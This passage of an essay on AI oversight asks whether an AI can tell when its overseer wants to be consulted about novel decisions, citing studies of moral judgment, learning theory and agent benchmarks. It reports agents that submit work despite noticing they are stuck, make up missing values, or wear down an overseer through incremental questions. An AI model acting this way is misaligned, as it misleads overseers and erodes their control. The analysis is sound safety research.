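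The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. It had been trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, so they gave it a version about magic carpets. They also gave it a gambling task with three options, although none of its training experiments had exactly three. Finally, they tested it on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately excluded from the training data.

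| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story (magic carpets) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure (three options) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because some tasks are harder to predict than others. Within each row, the extra training helped, including where the subject was new. The results for the original Llama may matter more for flagging. It had no special training in psychology, yet it did about as well on average as the psychologists' own models, and on the three-option task it did much better than a specialised model fitted to the nearest familiar experiment. We would expect this sort of result if the reply is right.

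Psychologists criticized Centaur heavily, but some of their complaints don't matter for flagging systems. In *Centaur*, a critique named after the model, Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues point out that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur never takes part in an experiment and only completes a story about someone who did. Neither criticism is a problem for the AI in the computing centre, because it has to complete a story about the overseer and doesn't need a theory of her mind.

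Liu and Ding (2025) raise a more important criticism in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. It did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but it could evidently predict a lot from patterns in the sequence of answers. A flagging system that relied on similar patterns, such as how often the overseer had recently said yes, might score very well in tests and be useless on the game.

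*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains how a high score can conceal this. In one task, a player chooses between two gambling machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and after 50 rounds the odds switch without warning. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right about most rounds but wrong about how the player responds to the switch, which the task is designed to study. When the researchers let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a specialised model was better both at predicting people's choices and at producing human-like ones.

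Novel decisions are rare in the same way as the switch, so a model of the overseer could score very well on average by predicting that she wants whatever she wanted last time.

### A shamed elder and a shaved one

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models respond to a change in meaning when the wording barely changes. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too familiar, so they rewrote 30 of them, changing the meaning with as few edits as possible. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The study had 374 Americans rate either the original or the rewritten set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models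 rated both.

On the original scenarios the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the rewritten ones the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People moved their ratings by 2.20 points on average, Centaur by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini by only 0.42. Some of the individual results are startling:

| Scenario | People: before → after | GPT-4o-mini: before → after |
|---|---|---|
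| Cutting an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The fall in correlation probably exaggerates the problem a little. People's average ratings of the rewritten scenarios were closer together, which tends to lower a correlation, and some scenarios, such as one about removing a pepperoni pizza from a corpse, were absurd enough that people disagreed about them. The models are also old. Three came out by July 2024, and the fourth, Centaur, is built on one of them. A current model's ratings would presumably reflect that the elder was only being shaved.

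The type of mistake still matters, because these models had learned a great deal about what people condemn and applied it almost perfectly when the wording was familiar. "Close an unused program" is also very familiar wording. If a file in the program shows that it has inhabitants, the AI has to give that detail more weight than thousands of cases in which closing an unused program was fine.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers wrote cases where breaking a rule might be acceptable, and found that a model predicted people's verdicts better when it reasoned step by step first. So part of the failure may come from answering without reasoning first. The survey also reports that on dilemmas about self-driving cars, large models' preferences broadly match people's but are much stronger, almost certainties where people are divided. An AI with this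 tendency might be quite sure that the overseer doesn't care about a game when half the people like her would care.

### Matching verdicts, different reasons

Newer models agree closely with people's verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 short moral questions to people and to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Three people judged each question. These three models matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another. The questions came from the ETHICS dataset, which has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of them before. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) urges researchers to check for this kind of overlap before they credit a trained model with understanding people.

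When people and models judged an everyday action wrong, the researchers also asked them to choose their grounds from a list of ten, such as harm, broken promises or disrespect. The overlap between two sets of grounds (the number in both divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement about verdicts can hide different moral grounds, and that models might therefore generalize differently in new cases. The worked example shows how that could happen, since the ownership and harm rules give the same verdict on every logged case but different verdicts on the game. But 0.35 isn't much lower than 0.42, and people who reach the same verdict often give different reasons yet still predict one another. The similarity among the models is more worrying,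 because if they all miss the same consideration, using a second model to check the first one's decisions will help little.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a clearer gap. They compared five models with two groups, of 125 and 742 people, who had judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. The models mostly ranked the doctor's character as people did, and rated it higher when the doctor reported the fraud. People rated the doctor who reported it as no more motivated to help others (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale) but more hostile towards colleagues (+0.66). Every model rated that doctor as more motivated to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did.

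An AI that thinks highly of whistleblowers might send a colleague's accusation straight to the regulator, expecting its overseer to be pleased. The overseer might well approve of reporting fraud, but she would first want to know who was making the accusation and whether he had just missed a promotion.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models listed in moral dilemmas to find those that only one group had listed. Consequences, harms and benefits made up a larger share of what only the people listed, while practical wisdom and ways of framing the problem made up a larger share of what only the models listed. The researchers chose the 100 dilemmas because the human-only considerations were concentrated there, so the comparison can't show how often models miss a harm. It does suggest that when models miss something, it is often a harm, and an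 AI can't apply the harm rule to a harm it hasn't noticed.

### Teaching the reasons directly

If models learn verdicts more easily than reasons, developers could train them on the reasons. OpenAI took a step toward this in December 2024 with a method called deliberative alignment. Earlier safety training had mostly shown models which answers were acceptable and left them to infer the policy. The new method taught them the text of the policy and trained them to reason about it before answering. OpenAI reported that this helped models handle kinds of requests they hadn't trained on, including harmful ones that were encoded or written in other languages. Those requests were new in form, but the policy already covered what they asked for.

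Anthropic went further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which mostly explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, partly because of how models generalize. A model that always had to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when this did the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. This is close to premise 3, since Anthropic is betting that a model will extend a pattern badly if it learns the behaviour without its purpose.

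A model could also learn to recite the reasons for consulting people without using them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' moral explanations on a scale of developmental stages that psychologists devised for people. Most adults reason at a middle stage, but the models clustered at the top, whatever their size. Some gave high-stage justifications for choices that matched a much lower stage. The paper's hypothesis is that alignment training teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. That hypothesis needs more support, but the mismatch between explanations and choices is a good reason not to treat an AI's sound explanation of why it should consult people as evidence that it will.

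Developers could test whether an overseer's reasons help a model with new kinds of decisions by training two copies of it. They would hold back one kind of decision from both, as in the test of weak competence, and show only one copy the overseer's reasons for the rest. If that copy did clearly better on the held-back cases, the result would support premise 3 and give developers a practical way to meet it. If it only wrote better explanations, developers would know not to rely on those explanations.

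### People in general and one person in particular

Human writing shows what people tend to want, but the AI works for one person. If 60% of people like the overseer would want to hear about the game, even a model that has learned this figure exactly can't determine from it whether she is one of them. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data largely lack information about individual differences and lean heavily towards people in rich Western countries.

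Telling a model more about a person doesn't always help. Wu and Dreher gave their models descriptions of simulated people who matched the two human groups in age, sex and student status, along with the version of the story each group had heard. The human groups' ratings of how far duty had motivated the doctor differed by about a third of a point, while the models' ratings for the two groups differed by less than a tenth. The researchers had also recruited the two groups differently, so nobody knows what caused the human difference. Age and sex are crude information, though, and Wu and Dreher mention other work in which models given the text of long interviews came close to particular people's answers. An AI that has handled an overseer's correspondence for two years also has much more detailed information about her than her age and sex.

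The record and the human data can also fill each other's gaps. Human writing suggests which rules to consider, and the record helps show which of them this woman follows. The combination fails where she is unusual in a way that ordinary business never reveals. For example, a computing centre's log would not show that she gave up eating octopus ten years ago.

Even a model that correctly predicted all the overseer's choices and moral opinions might fail to predict when she wants to be consulted. She might think sending flowers to a bereaved customer is obviously right and be annoyed if the AI asked her about it.

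Human writing contains direct evidence about when people want to be consulted, but it is skewed toward cases where they wanted to be asked and weren't. People complain at length when someone sells their late mother's piano without asking them, but hardly anyone writes about an invoice they were glad not to hear about. A model that learned from such writing might overestimate how often people want to be asked, though that would at least be the safer error in the game.

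### Creatures that already exist in print

The game is much less novel to a language model than to the overseer. Dai posted his example in 2018, and many models have probably trained on it. In 1965, Stanisław Lem published a story in which an inventor builds a miniature kingdom in a box for a deposed tyrant to rule. The inventor insists that it is only a model, but his friend is horrified because its tiny subjects suffer when the tyrant torments them. Philosophers and novelists have also written for decades about copied minds, replicas on Mars and intelligent machines that beg people not to switch them off.

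This greatly strengthens the reply. Premise 2 defines novelty relative to the consultation record, and many of the decisions that critics call unprecedented have a large literature. The overseer needn't have read any of it, because the told-now reading depends on how ordinary people react when someone describes such a case to them, and the stories show those reactions.

It also makes the reply harder to test. If an AI asks about the game, it may have recognised a well-known puzzle, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle decisions that nobody has imagined. Any example a critic publishes can become training data for the next model. Testers would have to write new cases, keep them secret, and hide the important detail among ordinary logs.

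The first people to write about something new may not be the people it affects. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without asking her whether researchers could use them. The cells kept multiplying in the laboratory, which human cells had never done before, and scientists around the world came to depend on them. Her family learned of this only in the 1970s, and many of them were angry. Doctors in 1951 routinely used leftover tissue without asking, so an AI trained on the medical literature of the time would have predicted that patients didn't mind.

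An AI that had read more widely might have done better. Nobody had written about immortal cell lines, but people had written for thousands of years about burial, grave robbing and what the living owe to the bodies of the dead. To apply that writing, the AI would have had to see a dish of cells as part of somebody's body rather than as hospital waste. With a new technology, the relevant evidence is probably usually in writing about other subjects. Where people already disagree, as they do about the minds of machines, the AI may learn from more reading only that they disagree.

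### Whether mistakes correct themselves

Supporters can concede that the AI's picture of the overseer will be imperfect at first and argue that it will improve. Christiano claims in *Corrigibility* that an AI that only roughly knows its overseer's preferences still knows that she would prefer it to know them better. He argues that it will therefore help her correct it, and that any new AI it builds will aim at her preferences rather than at its own distorted version of them. He compares alignment to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, while many pessimists compare it to walking along a balance beam.

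Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano replied that he expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a principle it examines. In 2017, neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

In a later online discussion, one participant argued that before conditions change, an AI and its developers can only speculate about how it will go wrong, and that afterwards it may no longer want their help. Another asked why an AI couldn't notice the problem and raise it just as it was entering unfamiliar conditions. The first answered that such realizations tend to come all at once, as when someone sees that they don't endorse one of their own habits. The other pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so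 in stages, with suspicions along the way. But a believer who took each doubt to a pastor, and let the pastor talk him out of it, might never find out whether his religion was false. The first participant eventually denied that there was a strict dilemma, and said only that the ways of going wrong are varied and hard to catch, even for the AI itself.

That argument was about motives, and an AI that makes an honest mistake about flagging is still trying to get it right. That should make the mistake easier to correct, but nobody complains when the AI closes the game, so nothing alerts it to the mistake. Christiano's argument gives it a reason to look for such mistakes, for example by showing her the ten strangest programs it closed each month and asking whether she would have wanted a say. But it has to judge for itself which programs are strange, and an AI that sees the game as a large unused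 program might leave it off the list.

Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a good argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way many people think human values are. Such an argument would have to show that an AI with slightly wrong standards for decisions, but identical behavior in training, would probably end up seizing power. The corresponding claim about flagging is much weaker and so much easier to support. An AI that follows the wrong candidate rule can remain obedient, honest and willing to accept correction while its overseer never learns that anything needs correcting.

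## Whether asking whenever in doubt avoids the problem

In the worked example, the AI put the chance that the overseer wanted to be asked at 8%, so it acted on the more likely prediction and closed the game. A careful human assistant who saw the same chance that her employer wanted to hear about something this serious would call and ask. According to this reply to the objection, the AI only has to notice that its candidate rules give different answers about a decision, and then ask, without finding out which rule is right. The overseer, rather than the AI, would do the philosophical work described in premise 4.

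### How sure the AI must be to stay silent

Let *p* be the probability that the overseer wants to be asked, *M* the cost of a missed flag and *N* the cost of a needless one. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of *pM*, and asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p > N ÷ (M + N)

If a missed flag is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, the AI should ask whenever *p* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The AI gives the harm rule a probability of 8%, which is 80 times that threshold, so it asks about the game. With a threshold this low, the AI's starting probabilities also matter much less. Even if the AI had wrongly taken the overseer's silence for consent and lowered the harm rule's probability to about 0.5%, it would still ask the next time.

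But someone has to choose the figure of 1,000. If the AI judges how bad a missed flag would be by what past ones cost the company, mistakes about the game will seem minor, because the creatures can't sue or cancel a contract. If it decides that a missed flag about an idle program is only ten times as bad as a needless one, the threshold rises to about 9%, and an 8% chance is no longer enough for it to ask. Designers can avoid relying on the AI's judgment by setting a high ratio for every decision, but then it will ask a great many questions.

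### Three rules, at most two questions

In learning theory, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes learners that can answer "I don't know" instead of making a prediction, and then see the correct answer. Any prediction they do make must be accurate, and the number of times they answer "I don't know" must be limited.

They illustrate the advantage with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes. It starts with a route that costs 13 and fits a plausible formula to the costs it sees along the way. The formula puts both other routes at 14, so the agent never tries them, although one costs only 12. An agent that identified which costs its data didn't determine would have tried the cheaper route. Similarly, an AI that predicts that humans don't want to be consulted, and never checks, can stay wrong indefinitely.

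For a finite list of rules, the method is simple:

1. Start with every rule that might be true.
2. For each new case, compare the predictions of the rules that remain.
3. If they agree, give that prediction.
4. If they disagree, say "I don't know", see the answer and discard every rule that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, since rules that disagree can't all be right. The true rule always stays, so the learner says "I don't know" fewer times than there are rules. With the three rules about ownership, harm and criticism, the AI would need to ask about at most two decisions, such as the game and the tasteless slogan.

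Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict every fight after being unsure on at most 89 evenings.

This guarantee requires the true rule to be on the list. If it's missing, the learner may eventually discard every rule and discover that its list was incomplete. But the remaining rules may also agree on a wrong answer, and the learner then gives that answer without any sign of doubt. An AI that had considered only the ownership and criticism rules would close the game, because the answer under both rules is not to ask.

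Designers could put more rules on the list, but the AI may then have to ask many more questions. In the earlier example of a log with twenty yes-or-no features, 1,048,076 possible descriptions had no recorded case. If the AI allowed every rule that could be written in terms of those features, some rules would disagree about each of these descriptions, and it would have to ask about each one as it came up. Even a modest list can require many questions. Li and colleagues consider rules that apply only when a certain combination of features is present. With twenty features, a learner that is free to guess can find the right combination with at most 21 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong may need about a thousand questions, and this number grows like 2^(n/2) for *n* features. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) examines learners between these extremes, which accept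 a few mistakes in order to ask less. That is sensible for restarting servers, but the AI could make one of those mistakes in the case of the game.

The overseer's answers also have to be free of errors, because a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true rule. For common decisions, averaging many answers solves this. For example, a developer might want to estimate what share of a large group of overseers would want to be asked about some kind of decision. By the formula Li and colleagues use for a biased coin, 185 independent answers are enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. But a novel decision may come up only once, in front of one tired person, which leaves no other answers to average.

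Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover differences that the computing centre's log leaves out. Suppose the AI asked the overseer in the spring about a large unused program, which turned out to be an abandoned weather simulation, and she told it not to bother her about those. If the log describes the game in exactly the same terms as the simulation, every rule consistent with her answer predicts that she doesn't want to be asked about the game either. The AI therefore has no doubt and doesn't ask, even if its list contains every possible rule about the features in the log.

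### A mentor with a fixed policy

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a harder problem, in which an agent may never meet the same situation twice and some mistakes are irreparable. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. This fits flagging, because an AI that fails to ask may never find out that it should have.

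Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, the agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as *T* grows. An agent that asks in an ever smaller share of rounds can therefore be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who would always avoid one. To prove this, the researchers divide the possible situations into so many sections that the agent never asks about most of them. The right action in one section gives no information about the right action in another, so the agent often has to guess.

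Theorem 5.2 gives conditions under which an agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic. The theorem measures simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, which limit how many patterns of answers the class can produce. With the VC dimension, the situations also must not be too concentrated in one place. The agent mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

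The share of rounds in which the system asks a question may approach zero very slowly. For situations described by *n* numbers, the theorem's upper bound on that share after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With twenty numbers, that expression falls to one half only after 2⁸² rounds, or about 5 × 10²⁴. This is a worst-case bound, and a real system might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

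Closing the game also changes which decisions the AI can face later, and the 2024 model's comparison between agent and mentor leaves out such lasting effects. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to environments that actions can change permanently. They proved that in these environments, regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than time.

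Both papers assume that advice carries over between similar situations. The 2024 paper calls this *local generalization* and defines it as follows:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, m(x) is what the mentor would do in *x*, and *L* is a constant. If the agent in *x* follows the advice it received for a different situation *x′*, the extra risk is at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*.

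### Similar in which respects?

By the measurements in the computing centre's log, the game is very close to hundreds of idle programs that the overseer let the AI close. If she cares about the creatures, her advice about those programs would be terrible if applied to the game. With distance measured this way, local generalization holds only if *L* is enormous, which makes the limit on regret useless because it is proportional to *L*. If the log also recorded whether anyone inside a program might suffer, the game would be far from all the other programs and the AI would ask.

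Goodman argued in a 1972 essay on similarity that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them similar means little until someone specifies which respects count. For flagging, the respects that count are those that matter to the overseer, which was the starting point of premise 3.

Plaut and colleagues partly anticipate this worry in the 2024 paper. The agent doesn't need to know how its situations are represented, as long as some representation satisfies the assumption. But the algorithm still needs a distance based on that representation in each round. They suggest that this distance could come from an out-of-distribution detector, which is software that scores how much a new input differs from past ones. That leaves the original difficulty, because someone still has to find a detector that measures the right distance.

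Asking whenever in doubt may still leave an easier version of the problem. A model trained on broad human data might already represent a game with sentient inhabitants as more like a kennel than a spreadsheet, even if no one has written a theory of what makes the cases alike. Developers could test whether it does.

### When no doubt arises

A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but the overseer cares about unfamiliar stakes. An invoice in a new file format or the first customer letter in Icelandic could trigger the detector, though she wouldn't want to hear about either. The nightly backup test may create a population of creatures and erase it an hour later, yet it looks like every other backup test. Strange inputs and high stakes often occur together, so a detector is still useful. It is least useful for novel decisions that look routine, where the AI most needs to know the overseer's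 reasons.

Lowering the threshold for asking when a mistake would do more harm doesn't help with these decisions either unless the AI's very small probabilities are accurate. If the AI puts the chance that she wants to be asked at 0.0001 when 0.08 would be reasonable, it closes the game without asking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the AI's silent decisions should have been questions, a tester would have to check about 3,000 of them at random and find none that should have been. A tester could do this for familiar decisions, but not for a kind of decision that has never come up, because there are no examples to check.

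Developers could run several models and have the AI ask whenever they disagree. This catches individual models' mistakes but not mistakes they share. An AI could also practise on thousands of simulated overseers whose wishes its developers had set, to learn how often it is wrong when it feels sure. That might correct general overconfidence. But to correct its confidence about the game, it would have to choose practice cases that resemble the game, and it would probably choose idle programs.

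### Five thousand questions a day

Suppose the AI makes a million decisions a day and *p* is above the threshold for 0.5% of them. It then asks 5,000 questions a day. At a minute each, answering them takes 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people.

Suppose also that the overseer wants to be asked about only 50 of the 5,000. If a needless question does one unit of harm and failing to ask a wanted one does 1,000, then asking about all 5,000 does 4,950 units of harm, while asking about none does 50,000. Asking still seems better, provided that she reads the last question as carefully as the first. The mentor in the 2024 theorems does so by assumption, because her policy never changes.

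People get worse at catching dangerous actions as they are asked to approve more of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking most users to approve individual actions and have an automated check review them instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of these permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

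Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so people may be more careful in ordinary use. But neither fact explains why the testers did worse as sessions went on.

The calculation changes once attention is limited. Let *c* be the probability that the overseer notices what matters when the AI asks her. The threshold becomes

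p > N ÷ (cM + N)

With *c* at 5% and the other values unchanged, the AI should ask only when *p* is above about 2%. The game, at 8%, is still worth asking about, but the 5,000 questions taken together no longer are. She would catch two or three of the 50 that matter, saving about 2,500 units, but the needless questions would still lose 4,950. If asking fewer questions kept *c* at 17%, the AI could protect her better that way.

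Asking better questions might help too. The users who approved 97% of permission prompts rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. The plans may have been worse than the individual actions, but people probably also read them more closely. An overseer would be more likely to notice the game in a one-page plan for freeing capacity than in the 400th request to delete something. But the AI would still have to decide that the creatures were worth mentioning in the plan.

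*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person whose attention many agents share. An agent that lacks some information can search for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask her. A successful search spares her an interruption and leaves her more time for the other agents. In this model, giving an agent more independent work can lead it to ask sooner and make greater demands on her, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. The model suits questions that old records may answer, such as which supplier she used last time. But searching old orders won't show whether she wants a say about the creatures. If she has time for 50 questions a day, the AI has to estimate what matters to her in order to choose them from its 5,000.

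Answers from tired users can also mislead a system that uses them to decide when to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's past decisions how often to check in. When a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred that this user preferred fewer check-ins and stopped pausing for approval on low-risk plans. If a real user approves everything because she has stopped reading, such a system will mistake her fatigue for a wish to be left alone. Hedwig still pauses when it detects signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, but this safeguard covers only the dangers its designers thought to list.

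Many people also give broader permission than they probably intend. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks that button to avoid approving each request to list files has also approved commands that delete data.

### Questions that change the person who answers

The mentor's fixed policy rules out another problem, which Dai raised in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. In a fast-moving world, an AI that defers to people might have to ask them about many things it's unsure of, and some of those questions might corrupt the person who answers. Dai thought caution alone wouldn't be enough, because people can want to avoid this risk without knowing how.

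Suppose the AI asks the overseer every week whether it may pause a slightly larger population of creatures. Each request seems hardly different from the last, so although the AI consults her every time and never lies to her, by autumn she approves something she would have refused outright in spring.

Rohin Shah, who wrote an AI alignment newsletter and later led the work on goal misgeneralization described earlier, answered that such a question would presumably also corrupt a person who thought of it herself, so the problem seemed to him independent of AI. He suggested that people could develop a theory of how values become corrupted, with the AI's help, and that the AI could withhold potentially corrupting questions until the theory was complete. He also expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, and a corrigible AI to take care once they had made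 this clear.

In his first point, Shah underestimates the difference in scale. A person might think of a few such questions in a year, whereas an AI could send her hundreds in a week and learn which wordings get approval. His proposal to wait is better, but the AI would need to recognise a corrupting question before anyone had a theory of corruption. Some decisions also can't wait. While the AI holds back its question about the game, it must still either leave the game running or stop it, and Dai had already pointed out that leaving it running isn't a safe default.

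Dai doubted that AI would be much help with the theory, because working out how philosophy should proceed is itself a philosophical problem. He preferred to understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or to use a design that relied on idealized versions of humans to undo the corruption afterwards. Shah had said he was most optimistic that deferring to overseers would "just work". He agreed that Dai's points counted against this, and he removed that optimism from his newsletter.

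This exchange leaves a gap in the threshold formula, where *N* was meant to measure the burden of a minute's interruption. If a question can change what the overseer values, asking it could do more harm than a missed flag, and nobody has a good way to estimate that harm.

### How often agents ask now

The reply also assumes that an AI in doubt will ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by putting three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some gaps were missing facts, such as how fast a "quick pit stop" has to be. Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Agents could ask a simulated human, which gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps.

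The researchers scored each agent by the harmonic mean of the share of its questions that were relevant and the share of gaps it asked about. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. This score limits false alarms, which Zhu's definition did not, but it weighs irrelevant questions and missed gaps about equally, far from a ratio of 1,000 to one.

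These were the results on the database tasks, where each model had three attempts:

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, even the best model succeeded only about a tenth of the time when it had to ask. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. No threshold for asking catches such confident errors. A model can also notice a doubt and fail to act on it, as Claude evidently did. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

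Claude also needed to investigate before it could have doubts. When Trinh and colleagues let it read the task and ask questions but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An AI that never opens the game's files would likewise fail to ask about many gaps.

The reply gets the most support from a training result. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones, and it became better at asking and at completing tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill that developers can teach.

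Newer agents ask more, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. The agents did much better when users said whether they wanted to be consulted. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review things first and 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead.

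Other work finds similar habits. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which all ten language models tended to ask too little, especially as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents made up missing values instead of asking for them. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of asking varied substantially with the software built around a model, so a developer can't assume that a model will ask as often in a new product. It also estimated that clarification would raise success rates by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and about 8 points when the context was unclear. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), questions about the goal lost nearly all their value once an agent was 10% of the way through its work, while questions about inputs stayed useful until about halfway.

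Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of real interactions with the company's systems. According to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

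These figures show that an agent can ask people many questions without being told to each time, but the questions were about ordinary difficulties. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) and clarify vague requests (13%).

### A test with creatures in it

In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, every gap had one correct answer and prevented the agent from completing the task properly. In the game, by contrast, an AI that never notices the creatures can still free the capacity and complete its task perfectly. Training an agent to ask when it would otherwise fail may therefore teach it nothing about when to ask in cases like this.

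A better test would use pairs of cases that look the same in the log, where one case contains a fact that the agent could find by looking but doesn't need for its task. For example, the agent might be told to close two large unused games, only one of which has creatures in it. Testers would first show a panel of overseers fair descriptions of both cases, then keep only the pairs where the panel wanted to be asked about one case and not the other. They would mix in strange but trivial cases, such as the letter in Icelandic, to catch agents that ask about anything unusual.

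The agent would get a full day's work and could ask perhaps twenty questions. Testers would count missed and needless flags and weight them by how serious the panel thought each one would be. For every missed flag, they would also check whether the agent had opened the file containing the important fact. An agent that never opened the file needs to search better. If it read about the creatures and closed the game anyway, it either didn't see that they might matter to the overseer or didn't act on what it saw.

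Some pairs should depend on familiar concerns, such as privacy, and others on concerns that the testers have invented and kept secret. If the critic is right, agents that do well on the first kind will do much worse on the second, even when they have read the same amount of detail about both.
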